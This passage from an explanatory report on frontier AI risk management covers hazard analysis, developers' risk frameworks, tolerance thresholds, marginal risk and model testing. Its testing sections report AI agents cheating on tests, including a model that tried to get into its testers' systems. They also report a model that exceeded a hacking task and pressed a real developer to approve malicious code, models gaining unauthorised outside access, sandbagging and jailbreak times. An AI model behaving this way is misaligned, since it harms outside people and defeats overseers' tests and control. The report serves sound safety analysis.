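Later applications found similar problems of timing and coordination. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a hypothetical AI developer whose staff work with a coding agent. One hazard was that the safety team shuts down the agent only after it has done damage, because approval took too long or the warning arrived late. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a sepsis warning system, an insulin doser and image generators, and found that its main steps still applied but needed adjusting for opaque models and complex outputs. Companies now use language models to draft hazard analyses, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one such tool. The hazards included a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report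 issued with unresolved errors.

STPA produces long lists without showing how likely each item is, and analysts can reach different results from the same material, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. A bank could reasonably use STPA early, while it can still change who controls what. It could then draw a bow-tie diagram for each serious harm and use FMEA for routine processes. Fault trees are worth the effort mainly where the bank has data on each branch.

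### Which risks the frontier developers assess

Every company has to stop listing somewhere, and frontier developers stop early. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety frameworks in force in late 2025:

| Developer | Risks covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations (under evaluation) |
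| OpenAI | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; with further research on long-range autonomy and on nuclear and radiological threats |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control, including a tendency to deceive users |

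The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai. After the institute's review, Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. Its August 2026 risk report examines eight pathways to harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Only Google DeepMind listed manipulation as a separate risk area, though the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess it. Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and decided that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". None of the five listed discrimination, mental-health harm or job losses. A company may still work on these harms under other policies, but the thresholds and release conditions in its safety framework don't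 apply to them.

Supporters of a narrow focus can argue that some harms cannot be reversed. A bank can refund a defrauded customer, and a regulator can order a company to fix a biased hiring tool, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Meta, for example, models a risk only if the outcome is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. Specialist staff and testing time are also scarce, and a framework that could halt a release over any of 24 kinds of harm might soon stop halting releases at all. Job losses fit such a framework especially poorly, because they depend on thousands of employers and no test of a single model would reveal them.

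Critics can reply that the companies choose which harms count and often explain the choice poorly. Google DeepMind, for example, attributes its selection to "early research" without describing a method. Anthropic omits persuasion because the risk is poorly understood, which would fail the rule that Campos and colleagues propose, since scientists have not agreed that the risk is negligible. Modest individual harms can also add up. If a chatbot with 500 million users contributed to a severe mental-health crisis in one user out of 100,000, it would affect 5,000 people. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes thousands of deaths, but a toll of this kind could build up one person at a time without looking like a catastrophe.

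Part of the disagreement comes from the measuring tools. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds suit risks to fundamental rights poorly, because a test of what a model can do doesn't show whether it treats people fairly. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, while others doubt that the terms of risk management can describe such harms well. The best approach is probably to use the power to halt development only for catastrophic risks. Dropping the other risks from the list would be much harder to defend, and companies can track them with measures that suit them, such as complaint rates or differences in error rates between groups.

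Deployers have a different kind of blind spot. The IBM developers prioritized risks to the product or the business over job displacement and users' privacy. Fifteen of the 35 described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job.

### What a missed scenario does to the numbers

A company's total risk is the sum of the risks from all its scenarios. No scenario can have a negative risk, so leaving one out can only lower the calculated total.

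Suppose the bank has overlooked a second kind of fraud, in which a caller with a cloned voice persuades customers to make the payment themselves. This costs customers $200,000 over the same period. The bank reports a risk of $120,000 when the true figure is $320,000, and if its tolerance is $150,000, it wrongly concludes that it is within the limit. The improved payment check cuts the listed risk by 60%, from $120,000 to $48,000, but it doesn't stop the second fraud, because it looks for unfamiliar devices and these customers are using their own phones. The total risk therefore falls by only about 23%, from $320,000 to $248,000. The bank also has no test, safeguard or alert for the calls, because it bases all of those on its list of harms.

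Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. They consider such figures useful for comparing safeguards but less suited to showing that total risk is below a limit. Even the comparison can mislead. In this example, the bank would choose wrongly if it bought the better device check when a delay on large payments would have stopped both frauds. An overestimate elsewhere on the list might cancel out the omission, but the bank has no reason to expect that.

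Industries with far more experience have made this kind of mistake. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021) notes that the planners of the Fukushima nuclear plant underestimated how large a tsunami could be and placed the backup generators together. The generators were supposed to back each other up, but one flood disabled them all.

Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats "completeness" as a separate kind of uncertainty, and its remedies include monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The bank could similarly count the confirmed frauds each month that match none of its scenarios. If 10 cases out of 50 match nothing, the list needs revising. A frontier developer cannot wait for the first engineered pandemic before correcting its list, so it has to rely much more on open-ended testing and near misses.

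## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The overlooked fraud mattered to the bank because the true losses were above its $150,000 limit. Where a company should set such a limit depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and what they would get in return.

### Four ways to state a tolerance

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a given harm | At most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more | Sets no limit on smaller harms |
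| Expected loss | At most $150,000 a year in fraud losses | Treats frequent small losses and rare huge ones alike |
| Scenario with a probability | At most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | "Damage" could mean a short power cut or thousands of deaths |
| Verbal level | "Low" | Readers cannot tell what it means |

Campos and colleagues, who give the infrastructure example, prefer to use expected loss in the long run. They suggest using scenarios for now, because nobody can yet reliably measure the severity of many AI harms. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continually, also defines risk as expected harm and sets a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component may contribute.

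A company that looks only at expected loss can overlook the risk of a catastrophe. A product that kills ten people every year and one with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million people both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. Many people would want a stricter limit on the second, so regulators often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

Risk levels expressed in words are the easiest kind to write, but they are also the hardest to enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The change in wording doesn't show whether the risk doubled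 or grown a hundredfold. Both ratings are estimates, which are useful for a decision only if the company has said which rating would make it stop.

Whatever form it takes, a risk tolerance should state the period and the risks it covers. A 1% chance per year becomes 9.6% over ten years, and a company that accepts a 0.1% chance of disaster from each of five causes accepts about 0.5% in total. US rocket regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly judge each risk separately and seldom say how much total risk they would accept.

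### Limits from aviation, nuclear power and British workplaces

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed the limits that regulators use in dangerous industries:

| Where | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million |
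| Many regulators | Death of any one individual | 1 in a million per year |
| Various industries and countries | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Acceptable level from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year |

There is little agreement about large accidents, even in industries with decades of data. The strictest figure in the last row is 100,000 times lower than the loosest.

A principle from British workplace safety law covers risks that fall between the two nuclear limits. The principle, which goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, requires a company to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The heating firm's carbon monoxide risk came to $10,000 a month. If a safeguard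 would remove that risk for $12,000 a month, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but under ALARP the firm would probably have to buy it. Critics say that the principle stifles innovation and is vague. The firm couldn't tell from it, for example, whether $50,000 a month would be grossly disproportionate.

The numbers themselves transfer poorly to frontier AI. A flight-hour is a sensible unit for aviation risk because the danger grows with the amount of flying, but a stolen model can do damage without any further use of the developer's product. A yearly limit makes more sense, though Koessler and colleagues point out that building a biological weapon may take longer than a year.

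A bigger problem is that the US nuclear limits cover only people near the plant: those within a mile for individual risk, and those within 50 miles for risk to society. A pandemic or a cyberattack could reach anyone, so a limit that protects a plant's neighbours well would be far too loose. If an AI company adopted the limit of 1 in a million per person per year and exposed all 8 billion people to that risk, it would be allowing 8,000 expected deaths a year.

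The structure of these rules applies to AI better than their figures do. The rules set a ceiling on risk that the company may not exceed, a floor below which it needs no further precautions, and a duty to keep reducing any risk in between.

### Turning a risk limit into something a company can test

Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions, because companies can measure a model's capabilities much more reliably than its risk.

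A made-up example shows how a limit on risk can be turned into a capability threshold. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model causes a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. It estimates that 20 groups a year would seek the model's help. Without safeguards, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000 before exceeding the limit. If safeguards stop 19 of the 20 groups, the model could raise the remaining group's chance by up to 1 in 10,000. The developer would then ask experts what a model would have to be able to do to provide that much help, and set its capability threshold below that point.

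The estimate of 20 groups is the weak part of this calculation. If the real number is 200, the developer has set its threshold ten times too high. But a developer that skips the calculation still relies on a guess about the number of attackers, and outsiders can't dispute that guess if it isn't written down.

A risk threshold also lets a company apply the same limit to cyberattacks and to weapons. Capability thresholds written separately for each might allow much more danger in one area than in the other. But a firm limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, exceeding a threshold could require the company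 to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

A year later, experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a more ambitious approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) would sort AI systems by expected harm into categories such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with its own safeguards. In the paper's illustration, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one are both unacceptable. Developers would classify a system before training and reclassify it during training, before release and whenever circumstances changed. For example, if someone found a new way around a model's refusals, the model could move up a tier even though it hadn't changed.

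The proposal uses scenarios where numbers would be too uncertain, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it in lower tiers. Where scenarios don't work either, it uses capabilities. Cybersecurity is the best candidate for numbers because companies already report attacks and because small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones.

The proposal also adds safety buffers, which move a system near a boundary into the higher tier. The buffer grows with the measurement error and with the severity of the tier. This is sensible, but wide buffers could stop the tiers from distinguishing between models. If the boundary for a serious harm is somewhere between 1% and 5%, and experts' estimates for the same model run from 0.1% to 10%, a buffer wide enough to cover the disagreement puts every such model in the top tier. For the most severe risks, companies may end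 up relying mostly on the fallbacks.

Within a tier, a company could choose any combination of safeguards that reduced the risk enough, which would reward it for finding cheaper ones. Or a regulator could require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They also accept that, with current technology, a sufficiently capable model may be unacceptable whatever safeguards the company adds if attackers can remove them.

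### No company has published a real limit

In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. Little has changed in later documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because the company promised to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the term. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 comparison found mostly qualitative thresholds and quoted Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

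xAI had come closest to a number. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. But these are test scores. Someone who asks 100 restricted questions may still get five answers, and the score doesn't show whether those five would help to kill anyone. xAI also defined catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted. That says which events count as catastrophes, but a tolerance would also have to say how likely xAI may let them become.

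The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still describes acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. It recommends, for instance, that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic explains that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. That is a fair reason to leave the tests open but a weaker reason to omit a numerical limit, because a company can set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 1,000, before it knows how it will estimate that chance.

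Every company that releases a model accepts some level of risk. That level is implicit in the safeguards the company chose, but outsiders can hardly infer it from them.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to absolute risk, meaning the total, or to marginal risk, meaning the part that one model or company adds. Marginal risk is often more useful for a single decision. If a textbook already contains everything a chatbot would tell a poisoner, blocking the chatbot's answer hinders chemistry students without protecting anyone. Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Koessler and colleagues favour it where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that companies state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than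 a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal risk cannot be measured where there is no existing danger to use as a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which AI escapes human control have no such baseline.

The dispute is mostly about which baseline to use when measuring the risk a model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as a world with only 2023 technology, from one based on the most dangerous models already available. The second can hide growth in total risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises comparing a model with standard tools such as web search, and warns against comparing it with every other available model, since some of those already lack adequate safeguards. Yet Williams and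 colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers.

European transport regulation uses a defensible form of marginal reasoning, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that rule allows no increase in risk. An AI company that accepts a "small" increase over the latest models can accept another one next year, so the total risk can keep growing.

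Suppose ten companies each have an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%, and over ten years it is about 39%. Each company can truthfully say that shutting down would only lower the yearly risk to 4.4%, but if all ten keep operating for that reason, it stays at 4.9%. To bring it down to 1%, each company would have to cut its own risk to about 0.1%. If the companies' failures are linked, the total could be higher or lower. Even one company's 0.5% is 5,000 times the highest level that any regulator in the table above accepts for an accident killing 1,000 people.

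A developer's marginal risk is also smaller when its rivals are more dangerous. *marginal risk is bs*, an online post, compares AI developers with a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. An example in the post's comments has three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Two of them together produce a 96% chance and all three produce 99.2%. The third adds only 3.2 percentage points, so it looks nearly harmless, but only because the other two already make a disaster so likely.

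The counterargument is that a company that holds back alone may achieve very little. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its promise to pause, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the example above, suppose one of the ten companies closes and its customers and staff move to the other nine. If the extra growth raises each one's yearly chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.6%, the combined risk rises from 4.9% to 5.3%.

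So the reply can be right, but it depends on facts that a company is badly placed to judge and has a strong interest in judging in its own favor. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". According to Williams and colleagues, for a company to weaken its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse, criminals would have to know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The reply is even harder to defend for accidents, because harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it.

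Courts don't always accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who got sick after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

A company should report both measures, because marginal risk helps to show what a particular release would change, but only absolute risk can show whether the total is tolerable. Anthropic's current policy goes some way towards this. Under it, the company promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risk even if their marginal contribution is small, and it needs its board's approval when a marginal argument plays a major role. Its August 2026 risk report covered both measures, which thezvi noted with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But disclosing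 a high absolute risk does not solve the problem if the company carries on regardless.

### Benefits to some people, risks to others

Under its policy, Anthropic also considers whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. The case for release can look overwhelming if we only add up the expected lives saved and lost. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so the model would save an expected net 9,000 lives a year. People would also die if the company refused to release it, even if nobody would blame the company for those deaths.

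The difficulty is that the patients and the pandemic's victims are different people. A patient who takes a risky drug usually gets the benefit and has agreed to the risk. Someone in a village without a hospital might get little from the medical advances and die in the pandemic, without ever having agreed to the risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that a limit on total expected harm is based mainly on concern for overall welfare, and that consent and fairness can require different limits. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

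Consent can't be an absolute requirement, because any one person could then veto every power station and every flight over a house. Instead, societies normally let a public authority decide on everyone's behalf, and they cap the risk to any individual, whatever the benefit to others. The British nuclear rules set such a cap. Frontier AI has none, which makes it much harder for a company to claim that the benefits excuse the risk.

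No one can measure AI's benefits well either. Maritime regulators decided how much benefit should outweigh one expected death by looking at aviation, using airline revenue as a proxy for the benefit to society. For AI, the same method would miss much of what the technology might contribute to basic science, which may never appear in a developer's revenue. It would also count revenue from products that do people little good. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high. Caputo and colleagues agree that benefits should count eventually, but would focus on harms until both can be measured better.

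### Who should set the limit

The Federal Aviation Administration sets a maximum rate for catastrophic aircraft failures, and manufacturers have to meet it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observed that decisions about acceptable AI risk are often left to the companies. They have the best technical knowledge, but it mainly qualifies them to estimate the risk and gives them no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. The developers of the most dangerous models are also under the most pressure to release them.

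Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through a democratic process, and Caputo and colleagues would leave it to governments and public deliberation. The objections to giving regulators this role are mostly practical. Regulators have less expertise than companies, companies may capture them, and they might have to produce their own risk estimates to check compliance. A national regulator also can't represent people abroad, who would share the danger of a pandemic.

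The public could help decide how much risk is acceptable through surveys or formal consultations, which the US nuclear regulator used when it set its safety goals. People's answers may depend heavily on how very small probabilities are described. Regulators have also looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, but people may not accept the same level of risk from AI, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it.

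Public authorities should probably set the maximum acceptable risk, with companies free to choose stricter limits. Until a government does so, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own risk tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other industries allow. An ordinary deployer can divide these decisions in a similar way. The heating firm may decide how much of its own money to risk on wrong answers about warranties, but it has much less right to decide how much carbon monoxide risk its customers should run. It should consult gas safety law and its customers before setting that limit.

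## Testing the model and the product

The heating firm can set a strict limit on carbon monoxide risk and still not know whether its assistant meets the limit. It has to test the assistant to find out, and the developer of the underlying model has to run tests of its own. Most of these tests fall into six kinds:

| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of questions with known answers | Whether a model has the knowledge that a harm requires | Whether anyone could put that knowledge to use |
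| Long agent task: the model works on its own with software tools | Whether a model can carry out many steps without help | How it does at work with no clear right answer |
| Red-teaming: testers try to make the system do harm | That a particular failure is possible | How many failures the testers missed |
| Uplift study: people try a task with and without the model | How much the model helps those people | How much it would help more skilled or patient ones |
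| Propensity test: the model gets a chance to misbehave | What a model tends to do in that situation | Whether it acts the same way outside a test |
| Product test: the finished system with its safeguards on | How often users will run into a failure | What happens if the safeguards stop working |

A developer can run a benchmark overnight, whereas an uplift study can take months and need a laboratory. It makes sense to run the quick tests on every new version and save the more demanding ones for models whose results look worrying. But a badly run quick test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the developer never runs the more demanding one.

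### From exam questions to long tasks

Benchmarks mostly measure knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a beginner in a laboratory also needs practical skill and some idea of what to ask, which a set of questions doesn't measure.

Many harm scenarios also require a long series of actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure of how well AI agents complete long tasks, called the time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of succeeding. Task length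 here means human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a program can check. Agents do worse on messier work. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a freelancer would do in two hours than to what an experienced employee would.

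Whether 50% is a useful level depends on the scenario. It may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but the heating firm would want its assistant to succeed at least 99% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and METR warns that the result would be very sensitive to broken ones. In a set of 100 tasks, a single broken task would account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

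Agents sometimes pass tests by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, built an automated monitor to catch this. The monitor may miss cases, so AISI treats its count as a lower bound. In one hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Cheating inflates a capability score unless reviewers find it and correct the result. It is also evidence of how the model behaves when it is stuck.

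### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, so that a low score reflects the model and not how someone ran the test. METR first uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main tasks, which it keeps separate because tuning the setup on them would inflate the scores. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish.

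For dangerous skills, the developer also has to test a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal hides what the model could have done.

Take a hypothetical developer that has decided a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve 30 out of 100 hacking tasks. In a plain chat window the model solves 12, but with suitable tools and time to check its work, it solves 38. A developer that ran only the first test would release the model without the stronger safeguards. Users would probably discover the better setup within weeks, because they far outnumber the testers and have no deadline.

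A model's success rate on a single attempt can also understate the risk, because an attacker can try many times. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. This helps an attacker only if they can tell which attempt worked, which is easier with a computer break-in than with a laboratory recipe.

A low score can come from a bad test as easily as from a weak model, so a developer should treat the score as the least the model can do and leave a margin between it and the threshold. In the example, a developer should not conclude from a score of 28 that the model's capability is below the threshold.

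A model could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, January 2026), a law firm's note on AISI's findings, reports that models could do this when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of models doing it unprompted. Several generations of models have appeared since. One warning sign would be a new model that does worse than its predecessor on dangerous tasks but better on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

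### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory skills that could be misused.

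The study recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly split into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a language model.

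The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although chance could explain the gap. It also had more people reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

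This is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The trial does make a very large benefit unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models over eight weeks.

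Part of the problem was that participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A better-trained user might have got more out of the same models, but if the harm scenario is about a novice, the test should measure what a novice can get out of them.

Another trial published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found much more uplift on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and even beat experts. The two trials are consistent if models supply knowledge well but hands-on skill poorly.

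Some critics think novices are the wrong people to study, because a trained biologist already has the hands-on skill and could do more damage with a little help. Anthropic has run exercises with expert teams, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both figures are graders' judgements, whereas a randomised trial measures the difference the model makes. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but asked what number would have met that threshold.

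### What a model tends to do

A model that can break into a network may never do so unless someone asks. Testers study its tendencies by giving it a goal and a chance to break the rules, then recording what it does over many runs.

AISI learned about one model's tendencies by accident. In July 2026 it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common test of hacking skill. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run it tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code.

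That is a rate of 21%. With only 43 runs, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, where safeguards are on and few people ask for a break-in.

A rate can also understate a risk. Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during other hacking tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents in all, a rate of about 1 in 120 million, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, so the model had no comparable opportunity in most of them. Companies therefore have to report a tendency together with the situation that produced it.

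Such tests can themselves do harm. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor runs in real time and reconsidered its test design. By October, AISI could resume most of its testing.

### Testing the finished product

The heating firm's finished product includes the filters, the hand-over to a person and the warranty records that the assistant consults. The firm can take most of its test messages from past chats, including the Spanish ones, in the proportions customers send them. It should add rare but dangerous cases by hand. It also needs harmless messages that resemble dangerous ones, since a filter that flags every question about a gas bill as an emergency will soon overwhelm the staff who handle real emergencies.

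A developer needs to test a model with its safeguards on and off. Suppose the model answers 300 out of 500 dangerous requests without safeguards and 6 with them. The safeguards stop 98% of the harmful answers, and 6 is the relevant figure for the product customers use. But someone who steals the model's file may get the version without safeguards, which answers 300.

### What a clean result proves

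Suppose the heating firm sends its assistant 300 test messages about gas smells and carbon monoxide alarms, and the assistant handles every one correctly. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

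(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a firm sees no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the firm would have only a 4.9% chance of seeing no failures, and at higher rates the chance would be lower. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, but nothing stronger.

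| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 50,000 similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. A firm misuses the rule if it quietly fixes the one bad answer and reports the other 299 as clean. It should run a new set of tests on the repaired system.

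Ruling out very rare failures this way takes a very large number of trials. Showing that the carbon monoxide error from the earlier example happens no more than once in 10 million messages would take 30 million trials without a failure, or 50 years of the firm's messages. The firm needs far fewer trials if it tests only the messages where the failure could happen. If one message in 5,000 mentions an alarm, then 1 failure in 10 million messages is the same as 1 in 2,000 alarm messages, and 6,000 trials without a failure are enough. This calculation holds only if the test messages resemble the real ones.

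The trials must also be independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but these may give little more information than 30 trials because answers to the same question often agree. In METR's data, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

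Attackers who adapt violate the independence assumption much more seriously. The 3/n rule assumes that every message is drawn at random from the same pool, while an attacker learns from each refusal, reuses whatever works and may share it. Suppose one wording in a million gets a dangerous answer out of a model. A developer that tries 300,000 random wordings will probably see no failures, and its claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 will be true. But an attacker who finds one of the bad wordings can keep using it, and the model will then fail close to 100% of the time.

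For deliberate misuse, companies learn more by measuring how much work a skilled red team needs to find a failure. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way around every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts several hours to bypass will stop a casual user, but probably not a group prepared to spend a year on an attack.

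### Tests that the best models have outgrown

We learn little about the best models from a test once they pass nearly all of it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and used it to re-estimate 14 models' time horizons (METR, 2026). Within weeks, the new set was nearly too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

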